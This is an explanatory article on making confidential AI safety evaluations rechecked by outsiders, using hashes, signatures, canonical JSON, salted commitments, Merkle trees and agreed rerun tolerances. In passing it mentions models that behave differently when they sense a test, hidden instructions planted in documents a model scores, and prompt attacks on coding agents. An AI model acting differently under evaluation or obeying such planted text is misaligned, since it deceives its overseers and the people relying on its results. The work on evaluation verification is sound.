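# Designing AI safety evaluations that outsiders can recheck when the data is confidential

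## What it means to recheck a safety evaluation without seeing its data

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model does, or could do, something dangerous. The tester sends the model a set of requests, records the answers, marks each one and reports a total. Companies cite these totals when they decide to release a model, and regulators and customers rely on them to judge that decision. In most fields, a sceptic can ask for the data and repeat the analysis. But safety evaluation data may include weapon-making instructions, private conversations or the model itself, so a sceptic often receives little more than the total.

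The developer owns the model, and the evaluator tests it. The evaluator may be a team inside the developer or a separate organisation. An outsider is anyone who has to judge the result without full access to what produced it, such as a regulator or a journalist. Rederiving a result means obtaining it again from fixed records by a stated procedure, without relying on the word of whoever reported it.

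In an invented example, a developer announces that its model complied with 12 of 600 confidential hazardous requests, or 2.0%, which is below the developer's own limit of 3%.

### The parts of one evaluation, and what is secret in each

A safety test is run on a particular version of a model. A product name doesn't identify that version precisely enough, because the same underlying model can behave differently depending on who serves it and with what settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of government institutes, therefore asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance (2026) to record the version, the provider and every relevant setting. The central part of a version is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external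 evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), weights need guarding because the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and a thief could misuse a stolen copy. Even a precise description of the version can reveal trade secrets about architecture or training, though an arbitrary identifier would avoid that.

The prompts, here the 600 requests, may be hazardous in themselves, since a realistic test of biological or cyber misuse has to include questions about real methods. They also lose their value if a later model is trained on them.

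The harness is the code that sends prompts to the model, collects its answers and passes them to a grader. Much of it can be ordinary public software. The sensitive part is whatever the evaluator added to get past the model's safeguards, because others could reuse a method that works.

The transcripts, which are the recorded prompts and answers, are usually the hardest part to release. In the invented case, the developer does not want the 12 compliant answers to circulate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed transcripts could expose information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. If the evaluator drew the prompts from real conversations, the transcripts also contain users' personal data.

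A grader, which may be a person, a small classifier or a second language model with written instructions, then labels each answer. An evaluator may keep the grading criteria secret so that developers cannot build a model to satisfy them. For some subjects, the criteria also reveal which missing step would make an answer dangerous.

The last two parts, the total and the safety claim, are normally public. They are different things. The total is 12 of 600. The claim is that the model stays under 3%, and a reader will naturally take it to cover more than those 600 requests. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the total supports that wider reading. Wilson's method for proportions, with *p* = 0.02, *n* = 600 and *z* = 1.96, gives:

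(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The resulting interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the industry ministry's website, describes such an interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. The developer can truthfully say that its model complied with fewer than 3% of these requests. But because the 3% limit falls inside the interval, the figures do not establish, at the usual level of confidence, that the model would do so on other requests like them. With 600 prompts, the whole interval would have fallen below the limit only if the model had complied with nine or fewer.

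### Secrecy on both sides

In the invented case, the developer ran its own test. If a separate evaluator writes the 600 requests instead, the developer still keeps the model private, and the evaluator keeps the test private. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. In their definition, the model owner *M* and the evaluator *E* each have a set of private information, *P*<sub>M</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub>, and a set of information they require from the other, *R*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub>. The problem is mutual when each requires something the other keeps private, so that *P*<sub>M</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>M</sub>.

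The evaluator wants proof that the tested version is the one customers will get, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator's queries. Most external tests already run through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every secret prompt. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep logs, but an evaluator has no clear way to verify that promise. To limit what the developer could see, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" test set and withheld their fully private one.

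Evaluators may learn more if they let the developer see the test. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to probe their own models. But they argue that deeper access to the model would give evaluators most of this benefit and preserve their independence, although evaluators would sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

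The strongest reason for an evaluator to hide a test is to prevent contamination, in which test material enters a model's training data. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of contamination by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Scores stayed near those of clean models up to about 10 copies, but jumped to the ceiling at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the training text.

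The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change lowered the scores to practically zero, the level of the uncontaminated models. The models had memorised solutions rather than learned to solve the problems. How well the models predicted the test text was a much more sensitive measure of contamination. With a single copy of that text in the training data, almost all the models predicted it better than the researchers' fitted curves allow for an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing power.

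These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and the subject was mathematics, so the thresholds may not carry over. In a refusal test, a model could similarly have learned to refuse 600 particular requests but still answer them when they are reworded. An evaluator would want to search the training data to rule this out. Developers hide that data for commercial reasons and because it may contain copyrighted work, or user data that privacy law stops them from sharing.

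### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the value to the file, or to construct two different files that share a value. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its transcript file on the day of the test and keep the file private. If a regulator receives the file a year later, it can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash to check that nothing has changed. Confidential files that are short or predictable need extra protection, because anyone who can guess a file's entire content can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

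A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. If an evaluator signs its report, the developer cannot alter a figure and still present the report as the evaluator's. The signature does not prove that the report is true or when it was signed, because an evaluator can sign a false total or put last year's date on a file today. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce signatures that pass the check.

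### Five checks, and the gaps between them

"Verified" can mean at least five things when someone says it of a safety result. Each needs different material from the developer.

| Check | What it establishes | What an outsider needs for the 12 of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The files are unchanged | A hash published at the time of the test, and the files (or a trusted person who can hash them) |
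| Recomputation | The arithmetic is right | The 600 grades and the counting rule |
| Re-scoring | A second grading of the transcripts agrees | The 600 transcripts and the grading criteria |
| Re-running | New queries to the model give a consistent result | The prompts, the harness, the settings and access to the same model version |
| Validity | The test measures what the developer claims | How the evaluator chose the prompts, evidence on contamination, and the reasoning behind the 3% limit |

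A file's hash will match as long as the file hasn't changed, even if a sum in it is wrong. If 21 grades are "complied" but someone typed 12 as the total before the file was hashed, the hash will still match.

A score can be added up correctly and still be wrong because the grades are faulty. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in a widely used public harness from the research group EleutherAI. When they fed it the benchmark's own reference solutions, it marked only about 70% of them correct. The code removed a formatting wrapper from each answer before passing it to a parser that needed the wrapper. Anyone who added up the grades again would have reached the same wrong score. The maintainers corrected the code in August 2025, after the researchers reported the fault.

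Re-scoring would catch a fault like that, but it introduces disagreement about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated graders from published research to the same 1,040 answers, which two open models had given under the same attack. On one model's 520 answers, one grader counted 1.9% as harmful and another counted 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them harmless. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks, so the graders disagreed on most of the cases that a safety figure depends on.

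Some of the graders' disagreements were mistakes, as when one grader flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different criteria, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story counts as misinformation. The choice of cutoff also changed the rate. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. On 600 answers, those rates would mean about 28 and 8 answers, so the first would exceed a 3% limit of 18 answers and the second would not.

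It is less clear how bad automated graders are in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared them with 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Wan and colleagues found that a grader with explicit written criteria agreed well with their only annotator (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they do not treat that annotator's labels as the truth. However accurate the grader is, an outsider who receives transcripts without the grading criteria and the cutoff cannot tell whether a grade they disagree with is a mistake or reflects a different definition.

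Even if re-scoring the original responses gives the same total, querying the model again may give a different one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") every time. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in the graphics chips' arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the grader. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a total, but an outsider who reruns the 600 requests should not expect exactly 12 again. The two sides need to agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure.

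Outsiders rechecking an evaluation also need the same model that was originally tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems evaluators run into, including providers swapping in weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less before release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

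Checking validity depends most on judgement. Even if an outsider reruns everything and gets 12 again, the 600 requests might be blunt ones that any model refuses, whereas a determined attacker would disguise them. The model might also have been trained on those requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that a model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test, and that it can pick up such cues without mentioning them in its output. No check on the supplied files would reveal a less flattering run that the developer left out.

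### What the network advises evaluators to publish

The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its members met in San Diego in 2025 and agreed that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They did not settle what evaluators should share. The Canadian post addressed that question, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written around the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, presents the post as a case for maximum transparency with selective disclosure.

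ISED asks evaluators to publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. The method includes the grader's instructions and how far humans audited its work. The post advises withholding datasets with safety-critical content, adversarial techniques that would help an attacker, and test sets that could contaminate later models. Evaluators who withhold a hazardous dataset should describe how they built and validated it, and include metadata and perhaps some synthetic examples. The post is stricter than common practice on contamination. It says evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the released part to generate similar training data. How much to withhold is still disputed.

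What to release also depends on who will read it. The public should get enough information to understand the result, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight organisations, may receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

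For the result of 12 in 600, a public reader who had everything on ISED's list could criticise the choice of prompts, the grading criteria and the width of the interval, but could not confirm that the 600 grades add up to 12 or that anyone sent the 600 prompts. Those checks need the kind of records that Charnock and colleagues include in the fullest of their three levels of disclosure to evaluators, such as full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets assertions. For example, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

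## Packaging an evaluation so that its result can be recomputed

An evaluation package is a set of files that lets an outsider confirm that the 600 grades add up to 12 and that the developer has not changed them since the test. The developer publishes some files and seals the rest, meaning it publishes only their hashes and either keeps the files private or deposits them with someone trusted.

### What goes into the package

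The developer in the invented example begins with a claim file. For each number in the developer's announcement, this file gives the exact published sentence, the value, the script that calculates it and the table that the script reads. The entry for 2.0% would name the script count.py and the table grades.json.

The exact sentence matters because people edit claims after collecting the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that someone rewrites after its approval, while the evidence, analysis and approval still refer to the old wording. Every document is authentic, but together they make the new claim look better supported than it is. If an editor changed "complied with 12 of 600 requests" to "refuses 98% of hazardous requests", all the hashes would still match. The developer should therefore issue a new package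 whenever the sentence changes.

The claim file also needs the counting rule. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audited the records of an AI agent called Praxa and found a test report with no "gating failures", although 27 of its 139 cases had failed. Both numbers were correct because the company's policy exempted known weaknesses from the gate. The file also needs a rule for missing grades. If *c* of the *n* graded answers complied and *m* answers have no usable grade, the true rate lies between *c*/(*n* + *m*) and (*c* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*). If the grader had failed on six of the 600 answers and the developer had counted them as refusals, the true number of compliant answers could be anywhere from 12 to 18, and 18 of 600 is exactly 3%.

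The grades table has one row per prompt, with a random identifier and a grade. A separate sealed file links each identifier to its prompt and transcript. On its own, the table adds little to the total, since a shuffled list of 588 refusals and 12 compliant answers is equivalent to "12 of 600". But the identifiers let a reviewer with access to the sealed files pick rows at random and read the transcripts behind them. Suppose the developer had mislabelled nine compliant answers as refusals, so that the true count was 21. A reviewer who read 30 of the 588 supposed refusals would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one of the nine, and would have to read about 165 for a 95% chance.

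The package also contains the grader's instructions, the harness and an environment file. The environment file records the exact version of the model and of every piece of software, instead of a name such as "latest". It also records settings such as the limit on answer length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits. The model scored 0.08% when answers were cut off after eight tokens (word fragments) and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. In a safety test, a low limit would make the model look safer than it is, because an answer that stops before the hazardous part looks harmless.

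The inference engine, the software that runs the model, also affects the result. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines on the same weights, prompts and hardware. According to Verma's account, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) changed by 8.9 percentage points, almost three times the developer's 3% allowance. Some differences between engines come from default settings that a user may never notice. On a mathematics benchmark, switching off one engine's penalty for repeated words raised a model's accuracy by 11.67 points. Among the papers surveyed that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

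The last file is the manifest, which lists every other file, public or sealed, with its hash. The developer signs the manifest, and this one signature covers the whole package, because changing any file would change its hash. An outsider checks the signature, then hashes the public files and compares the results with the manifest. The outsider then runs count.py on grades.json and compares the output with the claim file.

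Without a signature, a report is easy to alter. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common interface through which an AI agent shows a tester its answers, its tool use and some evidence about its decisions. The current version produces unsigned data files and web pages, which they acknowledge any party in the chain could edit. Someone could change 21 to 12 without leaving a trace in the report. They plan to add hashes of the test definition, the agent's version and the model identifiers, and signed statements about the report. ECP already has a file called a manifest, but it defines the tests to run and does not list hashes.

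Developers can use existing formats for all this. Tiltack and colleagues list several, including RO-Crate for packaging research files, the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV for recording which item came from which, and in-toto and SLSA for recording and verifying the steps that produced a piece of software. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence stored in these formats supports the claim.

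For the invented example, the developer could divide the material like this:

| Part of the package | Public | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim file | Everything | Nothing |
| Grades table | Random identifier and grade | Numerical score, topic, length, time and comments |
| Prompts and transcripts | Hashes, and a description of how the developer chose the prompts | The text |
| Identifier key | Hash | The link from each identifier to its prompt |
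| Grader | Version, cutoff, and instructions if they are harmless | Instructions that would help an attacker, and the grader's full responses |
| Harness and environment | Counting script, software versions and settings | Methods for getting past safeguards, and trade secrets about how the model runs |
| Manifest | Hashes and signature | Nothing, provided that the file names are neutral |

If a sealed file is short enough to guess, the developer would replace the plain hash with a salted commitment, which hashes the file together with a secret random value.

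### Canonical form

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, and there are many correct ways to write the same record. Most harnesses store results as JSON, a text format made of named fields. This is how a harness might write one row of the full, sealed grades table:

```
{"id": "q-7f3a", "grade": "complied", "score": 0.90}
```

If the developer loads the row into a database and exports it again, it might come out like this:

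```
{"score":0.9,"id":"q-7f3a","grade":"complied"}
```

The two versions have the same content, but the first is 52 bytes long and the second is 46. Their SHA-256 hashes are therefore unrelated, and an outsider who compared them would wrongly suspect tampering.

The solution is a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing a record byte for byte. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON. The software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes numbers and text according to fixed rules, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes. Both versions of the row then become:

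```
{"grade":"complied","id":"q-7f3a","score":0.9}
```

Both parties now get the same hash, whichever version they started from. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

Some differences remain even after this treatment. The rules sort the fields inside a record but keep the order of a list, so two copies of the 600 rows in different orders will have different hashes. The developer can avoid this by sorting the rows by identifier first. The rules also leave characters unchanged. Unicode allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and a program that silently converts one to the other will change a transcript's hash. The hash also changes if a program reads a time ending in "10Z" as a date and writes it back as "10.000Z", so programs should treat dates as plain text. Because JSON numbers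 have limited precision, Rundgren and colleagues require very large ones to be stored as text. Software must also stop with an error if it encounters "not a number", a value that some programs use for a failed calculation. A harness that uses this value to mark missing grades needs another marker, such as null.

It also makes sense to hash the original file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes two hashes for each grant application that a model scores, one of the file as the applicant sent it and one of a cleaned version. Cleaning removes hidden text and metadata, where an applicant could plant instructions to the model. An auditor who obtains the original can then check that the stated cleaning procedure produces the version the model read. In a safety evaluation, the two hashes would cover the raw responses from the model's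 server and the tidy records that the harness made from them.

### Three uses of a package

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested defences against attacks that try to make a coding agent leak a secret, and they distinguish three uses of their records. Anyone with the summary files and scripts can regenerate the published tables without querying a model. Recomputing whether a secret left the machine requires the saved network records and the agent's files from before and after each run. Rerunning the agent requires the original inputs and software, and the agent may still behave differently. Hashes link some of the summaries to evidence that stays private, and Singh and Srinivasa state that readers can use these summaries to check the counts but not to reconstruct the events behind them.

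For the 12 of 600, the three uses correspond to recomputation, re-scoring and re-running.

Regenerating a table takes little work, but it catches little beyond arithmetic errors. Creadore and Woakz took 8,843 records of an agent's calls to software tools, removed the identifiers, and checked 91 timing statistics with a second program that used exact fractions. Both programs gave the same results, including that 1% of the recorded calls had lasted at least 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or about 25 days. That is the largest number the database field can hold, and it appeared in 121 records of calls that the user's device had started and then abandoned. Among completed calls that the server had timed, 1% lasted at least 38 seconds. Creadore and Woakz say that they verified the calculations but did not repeat the original runs.

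Recomputing from raw records goes further, but it works only if the evaluators saved the right records. In an earlier batch of tests, Singh and Srinivasa could not determine the outcome of 60 checks of whether the agent had completed its legitimate task, because the checks depended on files outside the saved folders. For a later batch, they also saved the starting state, and a second evaluation of the saved files agreed with the original result in all 410 runs.

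A complete set of raw records can still be fabricated. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a system that keeps replayable evidence of how a model learns from checked proofs, including failed attempts. The design assumes that the operator is honest but may make mistakes. The same limit applies to the figure of 12 of 600. A developer who invented 600 refusals before hashing them could produce a package that passes every check on its files. Only a fresh run, or independent evidence of the original one, would expose the invented transcripts.

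### Why a fresh run gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, yet some answers in Larsen's tests still changed label.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A far smaller difference can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, after which the model is continuing a different text.

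Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order mainly to changes in the load on a server, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user cannot see or control who else is sending requests. The article also showed that a graphics chip gets exactly the same result each time it multiplies the same two tables of numbers. The variation therefore can't be fully explained, as many people had assumed, by the chip doing thousands of calculations at once that finish unpredictably.

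The lab also measured the effect. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, a large open model given the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. When the lab replaced the chip's routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, would not have been enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens but does not affect the arithmetic.

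Answers can also change when a server handles one request at a time. To save work, servers often store their calculations for the start of a conversation and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model used software tools at temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every recorded probability in all ten configurations tested. With reuse, one model took a different path in 37.4% of tasks when its weights were stored at 16 bits and in 82.5% when they were compressed to about four bits. When the researchers restored the same stored calculations before each run, the results repeated exactly. An evaluator who wants a repeatable test should switch reuse off or reset the stored calculations before each run, and record which method was used.

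Changing the software also has a large effect. When Verma switched between two routines for computing attention, a step in the model's calculation, 39% to 55% of the texts changed, depending on the model. Fewer than 1% changed without a switch. The scores changed much less than the wording. In one comparison, 55.1% of the texts differed, but accuracy was 90.2% with one routine and 92.6% with the other.

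A safety test should behave similarly, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much a token's probability varies between chips and batch sizes, and found almost no effect near 0 or 1 but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that a model that is nearly certain to refuse a request will probably refuse it again, and that any remaining change in the count, from 12 towards 18, will come from requests that the model could easily either refuse or answer.

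### Exact replay or an agreed tolerance

One option is to remove this variation. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, has a deterministic mode that uses the lab's routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows the engine by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% in the lab's own version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes such slowdowns as too large for serving customers and proposes a method that checks ordinary, fast output afterwards. For 600 requests, a slowdown of a third hardly matters. Exact replay is still hard because the outsider needs the same model, engine, chip routines, number precision and settings, and when the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer has to provide them. The test would also use a mode that customers may never get.

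The alternative is to accept some variation between runs and agree on a limit beforehand. A reasonable limit for the total number of requests the model complies with depends on how many are borderline. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the model complies with request *i* in a single run. The total averages Σ*p*<sub>i</sub> over many runs, and if the outcomes are independent, its variance is Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>). Requests that the model always refuses or always answers add nothing to the variance.

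Suppose the model always complies with four of the 600 requests, complies half the time with another 16, and refuses the rest. The average number of compliances is 12, with a variance of 16 × 0.25 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8, so the two counts would be within about 5.5 of each other in 95% of cases. If the reported count was 12, an outsider who got anything from 7 to 17 would have no reason to doubt it.

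That range also gives a dishonest developer room to misreport the result. If the model complied with 16 requests on average and the developer reported 12, a single rerun would usually fall inside the tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes the general point that one rerun cannot distinguish a false record from ordinary variation, and uses the median of several instead. Extra reruns by the outsider help only up to a point, because the developer's single run still has random error. If both sides average ten runs, the tolerance in this example shrinks from 5.5 to about 1.8.

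Both sides should also compare the results row by row. *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that two setups with identical total accuracy still disagreed on individual questions. If each side found twelve compliant answers, but for completely different requests, the totals would match even though the rows would suggest that something had changed.

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can make a much finer comparison. *DiFR* (2025) treats verification as a statistical test between two explanations. Either the provider ran the stated model with the stated settings and any differences are harmless rounding, or it departed from the specification, for example by using a compressed model or another temperature. The verifier recalculates the model's predictions for each recorded token and scores how well the token fits them. Hundreds of answers contain many thousands of tokens, so this gives far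 more evidence than a count of 12. However, only a trusted reviewer can run the test, because it requires access to the weights and the transcripts.

### When the grader is a language model

If the grader is a language model, re-scoring the same transcripts may give a borderline answer a different grade, because the grader's output also depends on its version, settings and server. The package should therefore include the grader's full response to each transcript as well as the final label.

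Saving the grader's responses lets a reviewer check how the harness turned them into labels, without calling the grader again. Verma took one fixed set of answers to mathematics problems and applied three rules for finding the final answer in the text. The measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. A safety harness that searches a grader's response for the word "harmful" could make a similar error, because the search would also match "not harmful".

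If nobody saves the responses, they can't be recovered later. In one of their experiments, Singh and Srinivasa left 12 runs unscored because the model meant to judge the agent's actions produced errors. They later replayed the judge to find the cause, but could not establish what its original responses had contained because they had not kept them.

A reviewer who does call the grader again needs the same version, which may no longer be available if an outside company runs the grader, because the company can withdraw it. An open-weight grader, whose weights anyone can download, avoids that risk, and the manifest can include the hash of its weights. The reviewer should also try a different grader or a human expert on some of the transcripts, because running the same grader again will reproduce its mistakes.

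Wattamwar and colleagues summarise several known biases of model graders, including a preference for longer answers and for text from the grader's own model family. They propose giving each grader a calibration record that lists the human-labelled examples used to test it, its agreement with those labels and the date. The testing software would reject a grader whose record was missing, out of date or below the required level. They recommend at least 100 examples and a kappa of 0.6 or more.

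For a test like the one in the example, a calibration set of 100 randomly chosen answers would be too small. At a compliance rate of 2%, it would contain two compliant answers on average, and there is a 13% chance that it would contain none. The agreement figure would then mainly measure how well the grader recognises refusals. The developer should add many more compliant and borderline answers and state how it chose them.

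### What a table of grades can reveal

A row-level table can be unsafe to publish even without the prompts, because readers can combine clues in the remaining columns with information from elsewhere. Creadore and Woakz warn that removing identifiers does not guarantee privacy, even though their own table had no names, account numbers or conversation text.

Identifiers can reveal information about the prompts. If the developer numbers the prompts in order, and the test covers one topic after another, the numbers reveal the topic. If the developer uses a hash of each prompt as its identifier, readers can test a guess at the prompt by hashing it and comparing the results. Random identifiers avoid both problems. The developer should also replace them in each new release, since otherwise a reader could follow a single request across model versions and see when its grade changed. Replacing them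 also prevents honest outsiders from following requests this way, unless a trusted reviewer keeps a record of which old and new identifiers match.

Descriptive columns are more dangerous to publish. Suppose that 11 of the 12 compliant answers were among 40 requests about one kind of weapon. The overall rate would still be 2.0%, but the rate for that topic would be 27.5%. An attacker could use the topic column to decide where to concentrate, but the public would also learn about an important weakness that the overall rate hides. A developer therefore can't simply withhold the column because it is hazardous. The developer could give the breakdown to a regulator, or publish it with broader categories after fixing the weakness.

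Publishing the length and time of each answer can reveal confidential details about individual rows. Refusals are often short, so a column of answer lengths may show which requests produced detailed instructions. If the prompts came from real conversations, someone who knows a user may recognise that person from the time and language alone. When a separate evaluator runs a secret test on the developer's servers, the developer can match the published times to its own logs. It could then see how the evaluator graded each answer and train its next model on those requests.

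The grader's comments need the most care and belong with the sealed transcripts, because a sentence explaining why an answer is dangerous may repeat the dangerous part. For columns such as length, the developer can follow Creadore and Woakz and publish how often each value occurs, without linking the values to rows. A reader can still recalculate averages and percentiles from these counts, but can't see which length belongs to which grade. Rare values remain a risk because a single very long answer still stands out. Grouping the lengths into wide bands would hide it.

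## Hash commitments: fixing the evidence without showing it

Once the developer has published the hashes of its 600 sealed transcripts, it can no longer change them unnoticed. But a plain hash hides only what nobody can guess. A commitment removes that weakness by hashing the record together with a random number, called a salt:

*c* = *H*(salt, record)

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer publishes the commitment *c* and keeps the salt and the record private. To open the commitment, the developer gives both to a reviewer, who hashes them together and compares the result with *c*. The record has to be in canonical form, or a stray space could make an honest opening fail.

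A commitment should be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the record from *c* while the salt is secret, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot open *c* to a different record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes commitments for training data, attributes hiding to the random salt and binding to the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. The developer should give every salt the same length. Otherwise it could move the boundary between salt and record, since "ab" followed by "c" is the same string as "a" followed by "bc".

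### Why each record needs its own salt

If the developer commits to each grade with a plain hash, there are only two possible hashes, because every grade is either "complied" or "refused". Anyone can compute both and read all 600 grades. A longer list of possible values adds little protection. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide for software that handles digital credentials, gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which an attacker can find with at most 83 guesses.

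The guide requires salts to be unpredictable, at least 128 bits long and never reused. A computer trying a trillion salts a second would need more than ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit value. If all 600 rows shared one salt, however, equal grades would have equal hashes. Readers would see a group of 588 and a group of 12, and could use the published total to work out which grade each group had. Opening a single row would also reveal the salt for the other 599.

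The developer can also salt and hash each field of a row separately. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), a proposed standard from the internet's main standards body, defines a format for signed credentials that works this way. The issuer signs salted hashes in place of the fields, and the holder later reveals only the fields it chooses. In a safety evaluation, the developer could reveal a row's topic and grade to the public but its transcript only to a reviewer.

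### Opening one record out of many

With a Merkle tree, the developer can commit to any number of records by publishing one value. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For four records, the tree looks like this:

```
root = H(h12, h34)
|-- h12 = H(c1, c2)
|   |-- c1 = H(salt1, record1)
|   `-- c2 = H(salt2, record2)
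`-- h34 = H(c3, c4)
    |-- c3 = H(salt3, record3)
    `-- c4 = H(salt4, record4)
```

To open record 3, the developer gives the reviewer record3, salt3, c4 and h12. The reviewer computes c3 from the record and its salt, then h34 from c3 and c4, and then the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the developer published that root. The reviewer also sees c4, which would reveal the grade in record 4 if it had been computed without a salt.

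A tree over 600 records has ten levels, so opening one record takes at most ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. The developer should publish the number of records with the root, because a root is the same size for 600 records as for 6,000. A plain list of all 600 commitments would also work, since it takes up less than 20 kilobytes. Trees become useful when an AI agent produces millions of log entries. *MemMark* (2026), a method for tracing an agent's stored memories, saves each record with the hashes that connect it to the root when it seals the log, so an auditor can check a surviving record even if others have disappeared.

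### Timestamps

A commitment fixes the data only once someone other than the developer holds a copy of the commitment. Until then, the developer can replace both the records and the commitment. The usual remedy is a trusted timestamp. The developer sends the commitment to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it without seeing the records. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, timestamps the Merkle root of each batch of records this way. Its planned final version uses providers that qualify under European Union rules, because the law then presumes that the data they stamp has not been altered.

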